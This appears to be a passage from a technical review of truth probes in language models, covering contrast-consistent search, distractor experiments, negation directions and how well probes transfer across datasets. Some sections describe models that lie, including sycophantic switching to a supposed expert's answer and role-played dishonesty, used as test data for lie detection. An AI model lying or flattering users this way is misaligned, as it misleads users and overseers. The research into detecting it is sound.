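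Neither theorem shows that a linear probe can express these classifications or that training would find them, as the paper points out. The first limit matters little on training data. The 2022 training sets held at most 600 pairs, or 1,200 texts, while GPT-J's activations have 4,096 numbers, and a weighted sum with more weights than texts can usually fit almost any labelling. But a probe that had only fitted an arbitrary labelling would do no better than chance on new questions, and CCS probes often do well on them. The main threat to the truth interpretation comes from other properties that a model represents systematically, and the researchers looked for these by experiment.

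### Random words and stated opinions

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research tested CCS on three models, mainly Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In the first experiment, they made contrast pairs from IMDB film reviews and added "Banana" to the end of both texts in half the pairs and "Shed" to the end of both texts in the other half. CCS accuracy on review sentiment fell to 50%. Many of the 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting point, instead sorted the pairs perfectly by the added word.

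In a more natural version, the prompt introduces Alice, an expert on reviews whose answers everyone copies, and gives her randomly chosen opinion of each review. CCS predicted her opinion, largely regardless of the review. The effect also appeared in a T5 model trained to follow instructions, but it was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times. According to a footnote in the paper, however, the probe might only detect whether the sentiment word in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the text, rather than track an opinion.

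A third experiment is closer to a test of transfer because it compares accuracy on two kinds of question. The task was to identify the topic of a text. In the prompt's worked examples, Alice identified every topic correctly except companies, which she always got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer on company texts while doing well on other topics. Farquhar and colleagues could see this reversal because they fixed each probe's sign using only the other topics.

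These experiments show that CCS training finds the most prominent contrast, which need not be truth. Logistic regression worked well in all the researchers' experiments, so the correct answers were still in the activations. Because the researchers trained and tested on the same altered prompts, the results don't show that a CCS direction learned elsewhere would fail on these texts. A direction learned from ordinary reviews might have ignored "Banana" and "Shed".

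### How a linear probe can learn a distractor

Marks objected in a forum discussion that the first result seemed impossible. A probe that detects "Banana" gives the same output for both texts in a pair, because both end in the same word. The outputs are both 1 or both 0, which violates the consistency rule as much as possible, so CCS training should not produce such a probe.

Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that the probe learns a combination of the added word and the answer word:

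| Added word | Answer in the text | Probe output |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | 1 |
| Banana | negative | 0 |
| Shed | positive | 0 |
| Shed | negative | 1 |

The two texts of a pair now get opposite outputs, so the loss is low. The answer CCS derives from them is always 1 for "Banana" and 0 for "Shed". Normalization does not remove this pattern, because the outputs average 0.5 for both answer words.

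A weighted sum can detect such a combination only if the model represents it along a separate direction. Marks thought models were very unlikely to do this for two unrelated features, and ran experiments to refute the idea. He put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities and trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B to detect whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. The probes succeeded, and he accepted that Shah had been right. After he shuffled the model's weights, the combination no longer seemed to be represented, so the representation appears to come from training.

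The correct probe for film reviews has the same form. If a favourable review replaces "Banana" and an unfavourable one replaces "Shed", the table shows which texts are true. CCS searches for a property of the question that combines with the answer word to produce a large difference. Sentiment is one such property, and the random word is another. A normalization that removed all such combinations would also remove truth.

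Laurito and colleagues proposed a more selective fix in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024). They group the contrast pairs into clusters by their activations, then normalize each cluster separately. If the "Banana" pairs form one cluster, the unwanted probe output within it depends only on the answer word, so subtracting the cluster's averages removes it. In their tests, this made CCS more accurate on texts with distractor words.

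The repair depends on finding the right clusters. If the favourable reviews formed a separate cluster, "positive" would be the right answer for every pair in it, and normalization would erase the difference between true and false. This is the extreme case of the label imbalance that Angsten and Hays studied. The method also doesn't help if the most prominent contrast is what people believe and no cluster separates that from truth.

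### Later tests

Schouten and Bloem's 2025 tests on Llama-2-7B covered nine datasets. With activations taken at the answer, CCS averaged at least 99% accuracy on three sets of simple statements from Marks and Tegmark. On harder material, accuracy depended heavily on the random start. It averaged 71% at the answer on SNLI, a collection of inference problems, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. On EntailmentBank, a set of science material, it averaged 82% at the full stop, with a standard deviation of 16 points. A single run is therefore weak evidence of whether CCS works on such a dataset, and a transfer test would also need many runs.

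They traced part of the trouble to the loss. A direction along which activations barely vary gives every text about 0.5, so it looks consistent without containing any information. The confidence loss counters this by favouring directions with a lot of variation, even when the contrast of interest is less prominent. Schouten and Bloem propose to measure consistency relative to variation instead. If s+ and s− are the normalized scores of the two texts in a pair, the quantity to make small is, in essence,

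E[(s+ + s−)²] / E[(s+)² + (s−)²]

This measure is 0 when the scores are exact opposites, 1 when they are uncorrelated and 2 when they are identical. The best direction can be computed directly by solving an eigenvalue problem, so the result does not depend on a random start. On city statements, with activations taken at the full stop, this method reached 99%, the same as CCS, compared with 51% for PCA. EleutherAI's earlier VINC-S also has a closed-form solution, and adds the requirement that paraphrases of a statement get similar scores.

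A closed-form solution removes the variation between runs, but it still finds the strongest contrast in the data, whatever that is. Schouten and Bloem found that CCS is unreliable on the datasets whose pairs do not isolate a single contrast.

Schouten and Bloem measured accuracy within each dataset, not transfer between datasets. There appear to be no published results for a 2025 or 2026 model that show how CCS probes trained on each dataset perform on each of the others. The closest recent results, in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), are for other linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B. The best evidence that CCS transfers on a text-predicting model is still Marks and Tegmark's work with simple statements.

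## Whether labelled probes show one general truth direction

Burns and colleagues suggested that models may represent truth in the same way across tasks. Probes trained with the correct answers can test this without relying on CCS. If these probes find no direction that works across tasks, CCS, which is trained without the answers, is unlikely to find one either.

The test is fair only if the labelled probes are trained on varied data. A probe trained on a single dataset can learn a pattern specific to that dataset, as logistic regression may have done in Marks and Tegmark's tests.

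### A second direction that flips with negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, set out to explain why probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones. They found two directions that separate true statements from false ones. The general direction works whether or not the statement is negated. The other works on plain statements but gets negated ones the wrong way round. In simplified form, the activation of a statement is

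φ ≈ m + t·g + t·p·s

Here m is an average activation, g is the general direction and s is the direction that flips. The number t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Like close association, the product t·p is +1 whenever the statement would be true without any "not".

Among plain statements, the true and false ones differ along g + s, so a probe trained on them learns roughly that direction. Negated statements differ along g − s. How well the probe separates them depends on

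(g + s)·(g − s) = |g|² − |s|²

If g is longer than s, the probe also works on negations. If they are equally long, its accuracy on them is at chance, and if s is longer, its answers on them are reversed.

Schouten and Bloem found a matching structure in Llama-2 by comparing statements that a city is or is not in a given country, where the country named was either right or wrong. The structure has three perpendicular directions, one for whether the statement is true, one for whether it would be true with any negation removed, and one for whether it is negated.

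Bürger and colleagues used their finding to build a classifier called TTPD. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), it learns one direction for truth and another for negation, measures each text along both, and combines the two numbers into a probability. Each measurement is a weighted sum, and a weighted sum of the two is also a weighted sum, so the classifier still uses a single direction.

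Bürger and colleagues trained TTPD on simple statements and tested it on 52 scenarios that were more realistic and in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct itself produced lies. The summary of *Truth is Universal* gives an accuracy of 95 ± 2% for TTPD, 79 ± 8% for logistic regression and 73 ± 12% for CCS. Bürger and colleagues later reported 93.8% for TTPD. So there was a direction that transfers well from simple statements to these lies, and CCS only partly found it.

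A reader of the summary asked whether the "general" direction might mix truth with something that never varied in the training data, such as the language, and so fail on French text. One author replied that they could not rule this out, but that the direction had still worked on new topics, new types of statement and different punctuation.

### Four studies with different verdicts

Later work on labelled probes seems to disagree about how widely a truth direction applies. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that each task has its own direction. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that consistent directions emerge only in capable models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* argues that general and specific directions coexist. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) emphasize in *Testing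 the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* how much these directions depend on the layer, the task and the prompt.

| Study | Model and layer | What the probe classifies | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azizian and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B, last layer | The model's own answers on seven datasets | Works among three factual-recall datasets; poor for most other pairs |
| Bao and colleagues | Eight Llama models, one layer each | Supplied statements | From plain to negated: above chance on 0 of 6 topics for Llama-2-7B, 6 of 6 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |
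| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33 | Supplied statements of five kinds, and several kinds of lying | Good among the five kinds; AUROC about 0.55 on two kinds of lying |
| Poulis and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, every layer | Supplied statements about cities, and sums | From plain to negated: AUROC near 0 in layers 4–10, good in the middle layers |

These results can all be correct, because the studies tested different things.

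### Layer, model and prompt

In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on plain city statements were nearly perfect on other plain statements from layer 4 onwards. Until about layer 10, however, the same probes reversed on negated statements, labelling true ones false and false ones true. This failure could not be predicted from their accuracy on the training task.

The formula above explains the change. At layer 7, the flipping direction s explains about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction g about 10%, so the probe's answers on negations should be reversed. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues analysed, each explains about 33%. By the middle layers, g dominates and s fades. Poulis and colleagues therefore see the two-direction picture as a stage in the model's processing. Marks and Tegmark had earlier found a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B.

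Bao and colleagues attribute failures on negation to the model rather than the probe. Success was more common with more capable models, occurring on four of six topics for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on five for Llama-3.1-70B before instruction training. But they set a low standard for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level.

They also tested only one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12 or 13, close to the point where g and s are equally strong, so we would expect a mixed result. Some of the apparent effect of capability may be an effect of depth, and Llama-2-7B might have a general direction a few layers after the one tested.

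The truth direction also depends on the wording of the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the direction for simple city facts was almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. But the question improved transfer between subjects. With the question, probes trained on two-operation sums, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple city statements, where transfer had been weak without it. Probes trained on one-operation sums had already reached 0.96 without the question. Arithmetic and geography share little vocabulary, so this transfer is good evidence for a common direction.

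Transfer did not extend to harder tasks. A probe trained on statements about whether two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on statements listing five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. Text length may also limit transfer. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found good transfer between short conversations that end on a lie but poor transfer to longer ones.

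### The model's own answers

Azizian and colleagues trained probes to predict which of the model's own answers to questions were right, which is a different task from judging a supplied statement. When a model answers wrongly because it has a fact wrong, its activations may represent that answer as true. A probe would then have to use another signal to predict the mistake, such as uncertainty or the difficulty of the question, and signs of difficulty may well differ between arithmetic and biology.

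Bao and colleagues applied a probe trained on simple statements to Llama-3.1-8B's own answers to trivia questions. About 55% of the answers were right. The probe classified 80% of the answers as true, and 64% of those were right. This means it accepted about 93% of the right answers and about 65% of the wrong ones. The direction therefore transfers to the model's own answers, but at this threshold the probe misses most of the errors.

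Azizian and colleagues also compared the probes' directions. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which they call near-orthogonal. This is a loose use of the term, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 in magnitude. Similarity did not predict transfer very well, with a correlation of 0.59.

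*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* offers a better measure, which weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it:

wₐᵀ Σ w_b / √(wₐᵀ Σ wₐ · w_bᵀ Σ w_b)

Here wₐ and w_b are the two probes' directions and Σ is the covariance of the test activations, so the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. In the paper's experiments, this measure explains 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The close fit is not surprising, because if the probe trained on the test dataset is nearly perfect, any probe whose scores correlate with its scores will also do well there. But it does show that two probes can point in quite different directions and still sort the texts in much the same way.

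Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six datasets together and still saw substantial drops on the seventh, which is a more serious problem for the idea of a general direction. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a more hopeful result in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. Their probes transferred well to new tasks after training on more than 40 datasets, while probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on others.

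The number of datasets might explain the difference. If each dataset's probe is the sum of a shared direction and an unrelated one of equal length, adding n probes makes the shared part n times as long but the unrelated part only √n times as long. The shared part would then be 2.4 times as long as the unrelated part with six datasets and 6.3 times as long with 40. The two studies also used different tasks, so this is a guess.

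### Truth and honesty

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* covers statements that are true by definition, as a matter of fact, by logic, within a fictional world, or ethically. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. They failed on two kinds of lying, but for both, the labels measure something other than truth.

The first is sycophantic lying. The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie, even if that answer was correct.

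In the second, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers labelled true statements as lies. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. If it had learned only literal truth, it would have scored close to 0, because its labels were the reverse of the truth. The result therefore suggests that it partly learned truth, with the sign reversed.

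A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each one. The paper concludes that a general direction exists and that probes trained on single domains had failed to find it. But this direction cannot represent literal truth, because a probe for literal truth would do badly wherever true statements count as lies. The joint probe must use something that changes with the prompt, such as whether a statement is what the user expects.

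The general direction may also be a sum of more specific ones. To test its effect on behaviour, the researchers intervened on Llama-3.1-8B while it answered factual questions. Pushing along domain-specific directions raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while pushing along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. These effects are small, but they give no sign that the model uses the general direction to answer correctly.

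### What poor and good transfer can show

Poor transfer does not rule out a general truth direction, because a probe uses whatever separates its training data best. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found five perpendicular directions that work across all domains, removed them from the activations, and still found directions that were accurate on one domain and close to chance on the others. A probe trained only on that domain can rely on such a direction and fail elsewhere, even though a general one was available.

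Good transfer does not prove that a probe tracks truth, because two datasets can share some other cue. The simplest such cue is wording. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested how well wording alone predicts whether a statement is true by training classifiers on short strings of letters and words from Marks and Tegmark's statements, without a language model. On most of the datasets, the classifiers did little better than chance. On the "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, they reached 99% and 97% accuracy, so a probe's accuracy within those datasets is almost no evidence that it tracks truth.

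Garg then tested the classifiers on other datasets and compared them with the published mass-mean probes for Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Negated Spanish translations | 50 | 96 | 99 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 49 | 97 | 97 |
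| Cities | Negated cities | 35 | 75 | 37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0 | 7 | 55 |

In the first two rows, the probes are almost always right even though wording gives no help, so something other than shared vocabulary must connect these datasets. In both cases, the training data combined statements with their opposites, which stops a probe from relying on a cue that reverses between them.

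The last two rows show results without that precaution. Number words that mark a true "larger than" statement mark a false "smaller than" one, so the wording classifier is wrong every time. The 13B probe is wrong nearly as often. The 2022 scoring rule for CCS would score the classifier's 0% as 100%. The 70B probe does much worse than the 13B probe on negated cities, so a larger model does not guarantee better transfer across negation.

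Garg's test covers only cues that a classifier can learn from the text. A wording classifier would miss whether two things are closely associated, because judging that takes outside knowledge. But a probe that relied on association would get negated translations wrong, and the probes score 96% and 99% on those. The remaining alternative is that the probes track common belief, which can't be distinguished from truth using Marks and Tegmark's uncontroversial statements. Bao and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts.
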